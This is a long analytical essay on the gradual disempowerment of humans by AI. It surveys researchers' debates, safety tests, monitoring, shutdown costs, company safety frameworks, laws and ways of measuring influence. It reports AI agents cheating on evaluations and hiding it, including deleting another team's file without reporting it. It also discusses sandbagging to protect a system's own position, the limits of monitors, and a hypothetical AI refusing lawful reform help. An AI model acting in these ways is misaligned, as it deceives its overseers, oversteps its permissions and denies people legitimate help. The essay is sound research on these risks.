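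The game gives some support to both predictions. Smarter advisers could make commitments easier to verify, which supports Kosoy's prediction. They could also make it easier to drop a check secretly, which raises the threshold for cooperation.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, doubts that people would ask the right questions or listen to the answers. He proposes a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", meaning that an AI that satisfies people's preferences won't create wisdom they lack. A director might want her firm to survive for decades and also want to avoid an awkward meeting this week. These preferences conflict, so an AI can't satisfy both. If it lets her avoid the meeting and the firm fails, her unhappiness doesn't prove that the AI was misaligned.

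Developers could build AI that pushed people towards wiser choices. Byrnes sees the attraction, but the developers would then define what was wise and decide which of people's preferences counted most. The AI would also steer people deliberately, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that alignment keeps them in control.

Christiano's reasoning about strategy-stealing suggests a partial answer. People who ignore good advice will lose influence to people who take it, so humans as a whole will keep theirs. Even if only 1 per cent of people listened, they might keep a hundredth of the influence that humanity could have had. Byrnes replies that this doesn't work for agreements. If half of the decision-makers let their AI negotiate a treaty and the other half think it's a stupid idea, the race continues. Similarly, a shareholder who protects her own savings by taking good advice still can't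 make every board keep its checks in place.

Honest advice from AI might also be hard to get. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson tries to make the strongest case against his own view. In his scenario, developers know how to align AI, but customers prefer systems that flatter them and their political side. Developers also find that a truthful AI makes them look bad, so they stop offering one on certain topics. They don't want to admit this even to themselves, and eventually their own executives have no truthful system to consult. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. He still thinks it unlikely to go that far, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, that truthfulness may carry over to other subjects, and companies could keep truthful models for internal use.

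### What safety costs in a race

Greenblatt's scepticism about the threat depends on developers being able to align AI to its users "with minimal alignment tax", meaning without making it much slower or weaker. Otherwise, people may know how to align AI and still not do it.

David Krueger, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, thinks this is the realistic case. He imagines a faithful AI that offers to build its owner a successor, and honestly says that the successor will probably beat the competition but has only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned. Krueger expects many owners to accept. If they keep accepting the same odds, and the chances are independent, it is more likely than not by the seventh successor that at least one is misaligned. The catastrophe would then involve a misaligned AI, but faithful systems would have helped to build it with their owners' informed consent.

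Krueger also points out that building an aligned system is different from proving that it is aligned. Good evidence that a system is safe could remain expensive even after developers had learned to build safe systems. A careless firm that skipped this evidence because its system seemed fine would release it before a careful firm that paid for the evidence.

Krueger and Greenblatt tested their intuitions on a contest. In Krueger's version, two teams of people and AI compete, and the one with more power after a week survives. One team asks its AI for as much power as possible. The other asks for the same, provided that its people stay in charge. Krueger predicts that the first team will win, but that its people will no longer be in power.

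In Greenblatt's version, the careful team tells its AI to make *the people* as powerful as possible. If alignment is solved, that AI can do everything its competitor does while using a tiny fraction of its resources to keep the people alive and deferring to them about how to use what it gains. The careful team then wins almost half the time.

He also works out what happens if alignment isn't solved. Suppose the careful team is anywhere between three months behind and three months ahead, with every position equally likely. It spends an extra month on alignment, which works half the time. It now needs a lead of more than a month, and it has one in a third of cases. Its chance of winning with an aligned AI is therefore

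$$\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{6},$$

a third of what it was. Greenblatt regards this as a serious problem, but an ordinary alignment problem, because a team that didn't care about control beat a team that failed to align its AI in time.

The result depends on the careful team being delayed only once. Greenblatt believes a single delay might be enough to produce AI that keeps improving its own alignment. He suspects Krueger expects the delay to recur. If every new generation of AI required another month's delay, three generations would use up even the largest lead in the example.

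Krueger's argument is strong as long as developers have to trade safety against speed, and that is a good reason to reduce the trade-off. The argument gives less reason to think that alignment would fail if it barely slowed developers down. But he also describes bargains that don't depend on this trade-off. An owner might agree to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let the AI have everything afterwards. People who refused would have to compete with those who accepted, and might have to take similar deals to stay in business.

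### Whose intentions count

Kulveit thinks much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "aligned". In a reply to Davidson, he takes it to mean that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't outrageously bad. He believes gradual disempowerment could happen with such AI, but accepts that it wouldn't happen if "aligned" meant that AI carried out what humanity as a whole would want on careful reflection. Davidson disagrees with him even under the weaker definition, and says he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment if AI were aligned in that sense.

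The modest definition is close to what developers are trying to achieve, but it leaves out most of the people an AI affects. The appliance maker's purchasing agent did exactly what the firm wanted, and forty buyers lost their jobs. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) accounts for such cases by distinguishing what an AI aims at, how well people can check it, and whose goals it serves. An AI can do nearly perfectly on the first two and still be misaligned because it serves one group at another's expense.

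*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes simulations in which an AI assistant helped one user in an environment shared with a bystander. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost power in between 27 and 96 per cent of the computer-generated environments, although nobody had told the assistant to harm anyone. More capable assistants didn't always do more damage. The result varied a great deal with the assistant's objective, even when the layout stayed the same, so developers may be able to reduce this harm by choosing better objectives. The simulations are very different from an automated economy, but they show that an assistant can disempower one person by faithfully helping another.

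Kulveit expects the AI used by companies and governments to serve the institution rather than the people in charge of it. He thinks chief executives and prime ministers already spend much of their time doing what their institutions require. If the American government's AI serves the state, officials may come to approve whatever it proposes. If it serves the president personally, the country has moved towards a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects citizens and the rest of the state to resist.

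He illustrates the loss of real power with His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. In the thirteenth century, the king had a large say in what customs his officials collected and how he spent the money. Today's officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no control over them. One reader objects that kings didn't lose power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and his son James II lost the throne when he tried to overrule Parliament. This is a good objection because a history full of wars and revolutions looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss. The example does at least show that somebody can keep a title long after losing its power.

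Davidson asks why the people at the top would let this happen when they could see it coming and change the AI's goals. Kulveit answers that their advisers might belong to the institution too. He imagines a polite AI telling a citizen that only massive reform of the government can save people from disempowerment. The AI then says it can't help destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and government systems are monitoring it, and offers some mental health advice.

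Davidson can imagine all humans, not just most, losing influence even though developers have solved alignment. He guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He can't see what would force the few dozen people in charge of the leading companies and states, or those living on income from capital, to give up everything. At worst, they could sit in a bunker while their AI systems competed, then take control of the winnings. They would also have time to respond, because the loss would be gradual.

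The factor of ten is a guess, but people who think the last few owners would lose out don't have a detailed account of how that would happen. Duvenaud says in his interview with Wiblin that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep receiving some small share forever, but he thinks they would be in a very vulnerable position. He thinks the most likely future is one where people are partly disempowered gradually, then fail at alignment or suffer a much faster takeover.

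Davidson and Greenblatt therefore have a good case that cheap and reliable intent alignment would let some people keep control, but they don't claim it would do the same for most people. Davidson expects ordinary citizens to lose influence once states no longer need their work, and Greenblatt says the typical person shouldn't find his argument reassuring. A faithful AI might well warn the appliance maker's largest shareholder in time for her to protect her position. The forty former buyers could get the same warning from an equally faithful AI, but they have no seat on the board and no work left to withhold.

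## What power-seeking tests, monitoring and safety rules do not detect

The forty former buyers can rely on an AI's warning only if the AI is faithful, and developers can't yet assume it is. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute gave five leading models a set of cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker), published a few weeks later, describes a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online.

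Developers and governments have built tests, monitoring systems and safety rules to catch power-seeking by AI systems, and these catch some of it. None of them would catch the appliance maker's systems, because those systems did only what their owners allowed.

### What a perfect test score would show

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One of the tests is for reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut to a good result instead of doing the job properly. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and measured how often each model cheated.

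In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the program that scores it, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

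OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent, and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Small differences mean little, since the 4.1 per cent estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has a margin of error from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The large differences are real, and the title of Cawley (2026) gives the reason they matter: *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. An agent that deletes a colleague's file to finish a chore might do something much worse when more is at stake.

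Reward hacking differs from power-seeking because an agent can fake a result without gaining any resources. But Gray Swan lists the test under loss of control, and like a power-seeking evaluation, the test flags actions that the agent's operator would have forbidden.

Suppose a model never cheats in any scenario. The appliance maker lets it make 10 of the firm's 1,000 daily decisions, and the rival lets it make all 1,000. The model's cheating rate is zero in both cases, because the rate is the number of runs with cheating divided by the total number of runs. It doesn't include how many decisions people still make for themselves.

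Better scores could even speed up displacement. Suppose the appliance maker's directors will accept five bad decisions a week. They can delegate about 62 decisions a week to an agent that cheats 8 per cent of the time, and 625 if the rate falls to 0.8 per cent. Real firms' rates may be very different from Gray Swan's, but a tenfold improvement would still let the directors delegate ten times as much without accepting more mistakes. This is no reason to prefer agents that cheat, since a firm under enough pressure from rivals may delegate to those too.

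Gray Swan's tracker also tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dark patterns (tricks that steer people's choices), which are closer to displacement. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0 per cent on sycophancy and 30.7 per cent on dark patterns, where lower is better. An assistant that flatters people could weaken their judgement and make them more dependent on it. But people can also come to depend on an assistant that is honest and very good, and many want to. When Anthropic asked 81,000 users what they wanted from AI, many described having more time for life outside work (Anthropic, *Public Benefit Report*, 2026).

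None of the tracker's nine risk areas covers how many decisions people have handed over to AI. No test of a model could measure this, because it depends on the firms, ministries and households that use the model. Measuring it would require studying those users.

### Monitoring and containment

Monitoring begins after testing, once the model is in use. A monitor compares what an agent does with what it has permission to do. At the appliance maker, it would raise an alarm if the purchasing agent opened a hidden account, deleted its own records or paid an unapproved supplier.

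On an ordinary day the agent places 3,000 orders, all within budget and with approved suppliers, and the monitor finds nothing wrong. The records might also show that no human looked at any of them, but this isn't a violation, because the directors told the agent to place orders without asking. To make it one, somebody would have to decide how many orders a person should look at, and the firm would have to accept the cost.

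Containment has a similar limit, since it raises an alarm only when a system tries to escape. The appliance maker's systems never tried, because the directors kept expanding what the systems were allowed to do.

People can hand monitoring itself to AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Because no human can read everything that thousands of agents write in a day, it includes a plan to record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for problems. The policy also anticipates a time when AI systems do much of the research behind the company's risk assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the company's models under that policy, already contains a section in which its model Claude reviews the assessment of misalignment.

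AI monitors are useful as a tireless second check, and so far they add to human review more than they replace it. If they did replace it, they might still catch every disobedient agent, but the people responsible for safety would, like the appliance maker's directors, be signing conclusions they had no independent way to check.

### An off-switch that costs too much to use

A shutdown test can show that an agent stops when told to, but not that anyone will be able to tell it to stop without unacceptable losses.

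In February 2024, criminals broke into the systems of Change Healthcare, a company that handled insurance claims for much of the American health system. The company disconnected those systems, which contained the attack, but pharmacies could no longer check what patients' insurance covered, and hospitals stopped getting paid. In a survey by the American Hospital Association, 94 per cent of hospitals reported financial damage. The parent company had to advance billions of dollars to keep clinics and hospitals going. The systems were ordinary software, but switching off an AI system that did the same job would have had much the same effect.

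The cost of shutting down an AI depends largely on how long people need to take its work back. Suppose a hospital uses AI to schedule operations and order drugs, and loses £2 million for every day it has neither the AI nor a replacement. In the first year, the staff who used to do this work are still there and can take over in two days, so a shutdown costs £4 million. Ten years later they have left, and the hospital needs 180 days to hire and train new staff, so a shutdown costs £360 million, even though the off switch works as it did before.

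A hospital might still shut down an AI that was poisoning patients, despite the difficulty. It is much less likely to do so to stop people gradually losing influence, because one more month with the system does hardly any harm. The same is true the month after, when shutting it down is slightly harder. This would have been easiest in the first year, when nobody had a reason to do it.

Payment and defence systems are harder still to shut down, because people depend on them from minute to minute. If a bank's AI approves every card payment, the bank's customers can't buy food by card while it is off. A country that relies on AI to track incoming missiles would be exposed to attack as soon as it shut the system down, so its government would want rivals to shut theirs down first.

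An off switch that works perfectly for its owner may be of little use to the people who have lost influence. In a democracy, even a large majority of citizens can't simply order a company to turn off a data centre. They have to elect a government that will pass a law, and the company can challenge the law in court. These protections are valuable because they stop majorities from seizing people's property on a whim, but they also prevent citizens from using the switch directly.

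A country can reduce some of the disruption from shutting down AI systems by paying for manual back-ups, spare staff and a second supplier. Shutdown would then remain practical for longer, but only if hospitals and banks were willing to pay for staff they didn't need on an ordinary day.

### Controls that restrict the wrong people

Control measures could also stop AI from helping people regain influence. Kulveit, for example, imagines an AI that won't help a citizen reform the government because government systems are watching it.

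Anyone who controls an AI has to decide which actions to forbid. If large institutions make that decision, they will probably forbid actions that threaten them, and a serious attempt to reform an institution can look very much like a threat. People trying to change institutions that no longer need them would then lose the help of the most capable AI advisers.

Some past reforms depended on breaking rules. In August 1980, workers occupied the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk and demanded an independent trade union and the right to strike, neither of which Poland's communist government recognised. An AI that helped only with lawful requests would have refused to help the workers.

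But most reform doesn't require anyone to break the law. An AI could help citizens draft a bill, prepare a court case or find out which companies had paid for a minister's campaign, and current assistants readily do this sort of work. If one refused, citizens could try another company's model or run one on their own computers, unless the government had restricted those too. The rule that blocks a reformer also blocks a general who wants help with a coup. Kulveit's imaginary conversation is a good reason to ask who writes the list of forbidden actions and whether anyone outside the institution can challenge it, but it isn't evidence that controlled AI will refuse lawful help.

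### What the company frameworks cover

Leading AI developers publish frameworks that describe which dangers they test for and what precautions they will take. Anthropic's policy starts with a broad category, "catastrophic risk", which covers the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, including "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Gradual disempowerment could easily fit that description.

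However, the policy sets thresholds for only four dangers. Two concern AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons. A third concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and applies when people rely heavily on systems that could carry out sabotage. This reliance matters because it gives a disobedient system more opportunities for sabotage. If the system would never sabotage anything, a developer can meet the standard however much people rely on it.

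The fourth threshold, for automated research, comes closest to displacement. Anthropic would cross it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI dramatically sped up progress. The company therefore plans to check whether AI can replace a large group of people, but its worry is that very fast research brings dangerous capabilities sooner and may shift the balance of power between countries. The precautions are better security, closer monitoring and stronger evidence that the models are aligned, and none of them concerns the influence that the researchers would lose.

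*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's risk report, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy for the models. Neither rating estimates how much influence people have lost. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that the risk report leaves out some risks from advanced AI, including mass job displacement. Anthropic discusses democracy and shared prosperity in its *Public Benefit Report* instead, and doesn't connect them to the four thresholds.

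The policy requires risk reports to cover at least the four listed dangers and explain how the company chose them, so Anthropic could add displacement without rewriting the whole framework.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose similar dangers to track. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. To join the list, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A permanent loss of influence would meet the last condition because it would be irremediable, though not instantaneous. But it might not count as measurable, since there is no agreed way to measure it. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the list in that version and left it to other company policies.

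Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework also covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, and models that might undermine human control. The addition may help protect culture from AI that systematically changes people's beliefs in high-stakes situations. It wouldn't apply if people drifted away from their friends because they preferred talking to an AI that never manipulated them.

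These frameworks focus on what a model can do and how it behaves, which is natural for companies that build models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains what could lead to a loss of control and mentions careful training, the ability to see what a model is doing, and developers' willingness to hold it back "when something looks wrong". A developer that examined the appliance maker's systems would have no such reason to hold them back.

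Competition also limits what any one company will promise. Anthropic no longer commits to meeting its strictest recommendations on its own, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The appliance maker's directors had the same worry about their check-ins.

### What the laws cover

Company frameworks provided a foundation for the laws, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, so the laws cover many of the same dangers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It defines this as a risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

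- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident rule excludes harm that builds up. If AI caused a thousand separate accidents, each destroying $500 million of property, the total would be $500 billion, but no single accident would reach the threshold. Displacement is even further from the definition, because lost wages and influence are not injuries or property damage. The appliance maker's systems also did none of the three things on the list. They broke no law and evaded nobody, and the directors signed the plan every quarter. A court might doubt that a signature is meaningful oversight, but it would need to consider this only if the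 systems had done something that would be a crime.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and did not require a single incident. But the harm still had to come through a weapon, or through a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime for a person. So removing the single-incident rule is not enough to make a law cover displacement. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's definition.

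The European Union's rules are broader. Under its AI Act, a systemic risk comes from the most capable general-purpose models and can affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition does not require a single incident. Under the code of practice that helps developers comply, they must always assess four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception and power-seeking among the possible causes.

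Under the code, developers should also look for other systemic risks, such as the concentration of power and threats to economic security and democratic processes, and consider whether a harm could compound or be hard to reverse. A developer could assess gradual disempowerment under these provisions, and if it didn't, a regulator could reasonably ask why.

| Framework or law | Dangers it lists | Must harm come from a single incident? |
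|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | No |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | No, but it must be instantaneous or irremediable |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, models that undermine control | No |
| EU code of practice | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, and others that developers identify | No |
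| California, SB 53 | Weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes by AI, evading control | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Largely the same as California | Yes |

All six tie the danger to a model and place the main duties on its developer, which would cause difficulties even under the European rules. Suppose ten developers sell agents to 100,000 firms, and together the firms stop needing most of their staff. Each developer can truthfully say that if it withdrew its model, its customers would switch to one of the other nine. Assessors who examine one model at a time could rate each model's risk as small and miss the large risk that the ten create together.

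The laws also choose which models to cover mainly by how much computing power was used to train them. California's threshold is $10^{26}$ operations, and the EU presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ poses systemic risk. This is a sensible way to find models that might have dangerous new abilities, but whether AI displaces people depends more on price and reliability. A small, cheap model below both thresholds might be good enough to take over a job such as buying steel.

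Lawmakers shouldn't necessarily add displacement to these laws. A developer can test whether its model helps people make a weapon, and refuse to release it if it does, but it can't know what 100,000 customers will do with a good purchasing agent and has no authority over whom they employ. Employment law, competition law and taxes apply to those customers directly. The narrow definitions also let companies understand their duty and regulators prove a breach. But compliance with a law about weapons and runaway models is not evidence that people are keeping their influence.

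### What these defences still protect

Tests, monitoring and shutdown remain the main defence against AI that seeks power. People might get only one chance to stop a takeover, because a hostile system would resist correction.

These measures also help with gradual disempowerment, the slower danger. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people can leave most of the work on it until later, because they will understand the problem better as it develops and will have powerful AI to help solve it. This depends on the AI not sabotaging the work. A system trying to keep its position could give slightly worse advice whenever someone asked how to reduce its role, and each answer might look like an honest mistake.

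Safety researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Anthropic assesses a form of it in which a model underperforms slightly on many tasks, and concludes that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from it. The British finding that most of the models wouldn't admit to cheating is a reason to keep checking. If these defences work, people who are slowly losing influence will at least be able to trust what AI tells them about that loss.

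The case for waiting is weaker when delay makes the loss harder to undo. The hospital had ten years to notice its growing dependence. By the tenth year, a shutdown cost 90 times as much, so even honest, accurate advice would have been very expensive to follow.

Good tests and monitoring could help the appliance maker's board find out whether its planning system is honest or is protecting its own position. If the system is honest, the board can believe its estimate of the cost of bringing back the human buyers. That estimate will probably rise every year, as the former buyers retire or forget how to do the job.

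## Measuring how much influence people still have

The appliance maker's accounts record sales, profits and wages, which could all improve for years while the board loses its ability to change course. The accounts don't record what it would cost to bring back the buyers, and no statistics office publishes a comparable figure for a whole country.

Records of who formally decides are a poor measure of influence. No British monarch has refused to approve a bill since 1708, and Thomas Jefferson vetoed nothing in eight years as president of the United States. Yet British monarchs now have almost no say over legislation, while Jefferson had a great deal because his allies ran Congress and rarely sent him a bill he disliked. Similarly, the appliance maker's directors would approve every plan whether they had lost control or the system had learned exactly what they wanted.

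Growth can also hide a loss of influence. Suppose workers earn 60 of the 100 units that an economy produces. Output then rises tenfold, and the workers' share falls to 10 per cent. They now earn 100 units, two-thirds more than before, so a survey of living standards would show an improvement. But businesses that once made most of their sales to workers can now do well while ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that rapid growth could mask this kind of relative disempowerment.

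### What counts as control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, people who want the sun to rise don't control the sunrise, because it would happen anyway. Similarly, if the plant would close whatever the directors thought, their signatures approving the closure are no evidence of control.

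Control in this sense has four requirements:

- People can set goals and change them later.
- They have a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting on it.
- They have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The parts of their organisation pursue compatible goals.

The appliance maker's board can still set the goal of keeping the plant open, but it fails the second requirement because nobody can check the system's figures, and the third because nobody can draw up another plan or reassure the lenders. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control without AI gaining it, for example when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court.

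They also insist that control is always relative to particular people and a level of decision. The largest shareholder may keep control of the firm when the buyers have lost any say in it, and a board can lose control of purchasing but keep control of strategy. A figure for "human control" therefore means little unless we know which humans and which decisions it covers.

The definition leaves the meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" to whoever applies it. This is a problem because people who lose influence may lower their goals to match and then go on achieving them. For example, if the board gives up on saving plants and aims only to choose the colour of the toasters, it may seem to be back in control.

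*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is less vulnerable to this problem. Its scale of effective human agency, $H_{\text{agency}}$, concerns people's practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. People can have this ability without using it or supervising every action. But only the two ends of the scale are defined. Nobody has worked out what a society at 0.5 would look like, or whether a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 matters as much as one from 0.3 to 0.2.

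The chance of avoiding a permanent loss of influence, $Q_{\text{agency}}$, needs a separate estimate from present influence, $H_{\text{agency}}$. Suppose one country has an $H_{\text{agency}}$ of 0.3 and a $Q_{\text{agency}}$ of 0.95, while another has 0.7 and 0.5. People in the second country have more influence today but face a 50 per cent risk of losing it permanently, compared with 5 per cent in the first. A survey of present influence would therefore not identify the country at greater risk.

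Researchers can measure how long people would need to take work back from AI, like the hospital's 180 days, and whether anyone has practised doing it. Both are easier to establish than whether people can recover their influence at all, because even fifty years without a recovery wouldn't prove that it was impossible.

### What could be counted today

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and the state. Governments already publish a few of them, and researchers could approximate most of the others.

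| Indicator | What someone could count today | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | The figure in the national accounts | A few very highly paid people could keep it up |
| AI's share of GDP | Sales of AI services | Cheap AI can replace a lot of work and add little to sales |
| Major company decisions made mainly by AI | Board papers and approval records from a sample of firms | A person may sign without deciding |
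| Unsupervised spending by AI | Payments that agents make without individual approval | One approved merger may matter more than a million small orders |
| Wealth in AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Company values and profits by industry | The same people may own both |
| Widely seen content made mainly by AI | Labels on the most popular songs and videos | An algorithm may decide which human work anyone sees |
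| Relationships with AI | Surveys of whom people confide in | Some people may use AI to practise for human friendships |
| Complexity of laws | Length and number of cross-references | A short law can hand every decision to an automated agency |
| AI's role in courts, policy and policing | Purchases of AI systems and official disclosures | Officials may use AI without disclosing it |
| Effect of votes and protests | How often policy follows majority opinion | Governments may shape that opinion first |

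AI's share of GDP could even fall as displacement grows. Suppose the appliance maker's forty buyers cost it $4 million a year and the agents that replaced them cost $200,000. If competition among AI companies halves the price of agents, spending on them falls to $100,000 for the same work. Economists could instead estimate what people would charge for that work, but this would exaggerate AI's importance for tasks that nobody would have paid a person to do.

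Spending on AI is also different from spending by AI. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, but people chose to spend that money. An agent that picks a steel supplier decides where somebody else's money goes, and ordinary company accounts don't distinguish its orders from a human buyer's.

Political influence is hard to measure even without AI. In a 2014 paper, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with policy on 1,779 questions in the United States. They found that ordinary citizens' preferences had almost no effect on policy once they accounted for those of wealthy people and interest groups. Critics replied that ordinary and wealthy Americans agree on most questions, so ordinary people often get what they want anyway. Researchers who disagree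 about how much influence people have might still agree that it had changed if they repeated the same measurement for decades. They would need to start before AI has had much effect.

### Distorted judgement in 1.5 million conversations

The most detailed data so far are about individuals. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write the gradual disempowerment paper.

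To protect users' privacy, AI did the reading. A small Claude model first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user meant harm. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for three kinds of distortion:

- **Reality:** the AI encourages false beliefs, for example by telling a user that a technical glitch proves somebody is spying on them.
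- **Value judgement:** the user hands moral judgement to the AI, for example by asking whether a partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- **Action:** the AI takes over choices that depend on the user's values, for example by writing every message in a courtship and specifying when to send it.

These ratings cover the potential for distortion, because a chat rarely reveals what somebody truly values or does next. The model rated 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300, as having severe potential for reality distortion. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Severe potential for the other two kinds of distortion was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000.

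Most of the risk was in conversations about personal topics. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. Software development made up around 40 per cent of use, and less than 1 per cent of those conversations had the same potential.

In some conversations, the harm had visibly happened. In about 0.048 per cent (roughly 720 conversations in the sample), users adopted distorted beliefs, and some ended relationships or prepared public announcements as a result. In another 0.018 per cent (roughly 270), users had typically sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". There were no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements, but the model could only detect harm that users revealed in the same conversation.

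The researchers therefore think the true rates are probably higher. But when a problem is this rare, a few false alarms can inflate the count. If the model wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent. When the researchers compared the model's ratings with human ratings, more than 95 per cent were within one level of each other. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a model that rated every moderate case as severe would also meet it.

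To look for a trend, the researchers applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate and severe potential for distortion became more common, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. The growing popularity of personal topics explains only part of the rise, because the rate also rose within those topics. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models. However, the rise took several months, and users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have started leaving ratings.

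Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. They also did so when they had adopted false beliefs, but not when they regretted what they had done. This partly supports Sahoo's worry that people may not feel a loss of influence, and it makes customer satisfaction a bad way to detect that loss.

The study covers one company's chatbot, and other chatbots may have quite different rates. It also analyzes each conversation separately, so it can't show whether a person becomes more dependent over a year.

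### From one person's judgement to a society's influence

Even a rate of zero wouldn't show that people were keeping their influence over society. The study would find little disempowerment in the appliance maker's conversations with its AI, because the directors believe nothing false and get the plan they asked for. *Who's in Charge?* also doesn't count the loss of a skill as disempowerment unless people need that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. It gives the example of somebody who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. That's reasonable for one sailor, but if every sailor forgets, nobody can teach the skill when the satellites fail.

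Conversely, thousands of people could fall for conspiracy theories with a chatbot's help while elections, unions and markets kept working much as before.

Individual distortions matter most to a society when they all point the same way. Suppose a million people vote, and conversations with AI persuade 12,000 of them to switch sides. If they switch in random directions, the switches nearly cancel out, and one side typically gains only about a hundred voters. If they all switch the same way, that side gains 12,000. Each conversation might look equally mild in both cases, so researchers would have to compare many people's conversations about the same question to tell the cases apart.

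### Jobs and delegated work

The United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, take this estimate from a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that a former commerce secretary co-founded. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

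This pattern fits the story of the appliance maker's missing trainees, but it doesn't show that AI caused the gap. Interest rates rose, and many companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, both of which could also have contributed. The estimate also assumes that growth would otherwise have continued as before.

The figures for beginners are more suggestive. In industries that use AI widely, entry-level jobs' share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021. The share barely changed across the broader economy. But that average includes the hiring boom after the pandemic, and industries such as software might have cut back on hiring beginners even without AI. Comparing similar firms in the same industry that adopted AI at different times would provide better evidence.

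AI companies are useful to study because they adopt their own products early. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's research. Udinmwen reports that the agents complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Results vary widely by type of task. The agents succeed at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but fail at 75 per cent of difficult coding tasks for running finished models.

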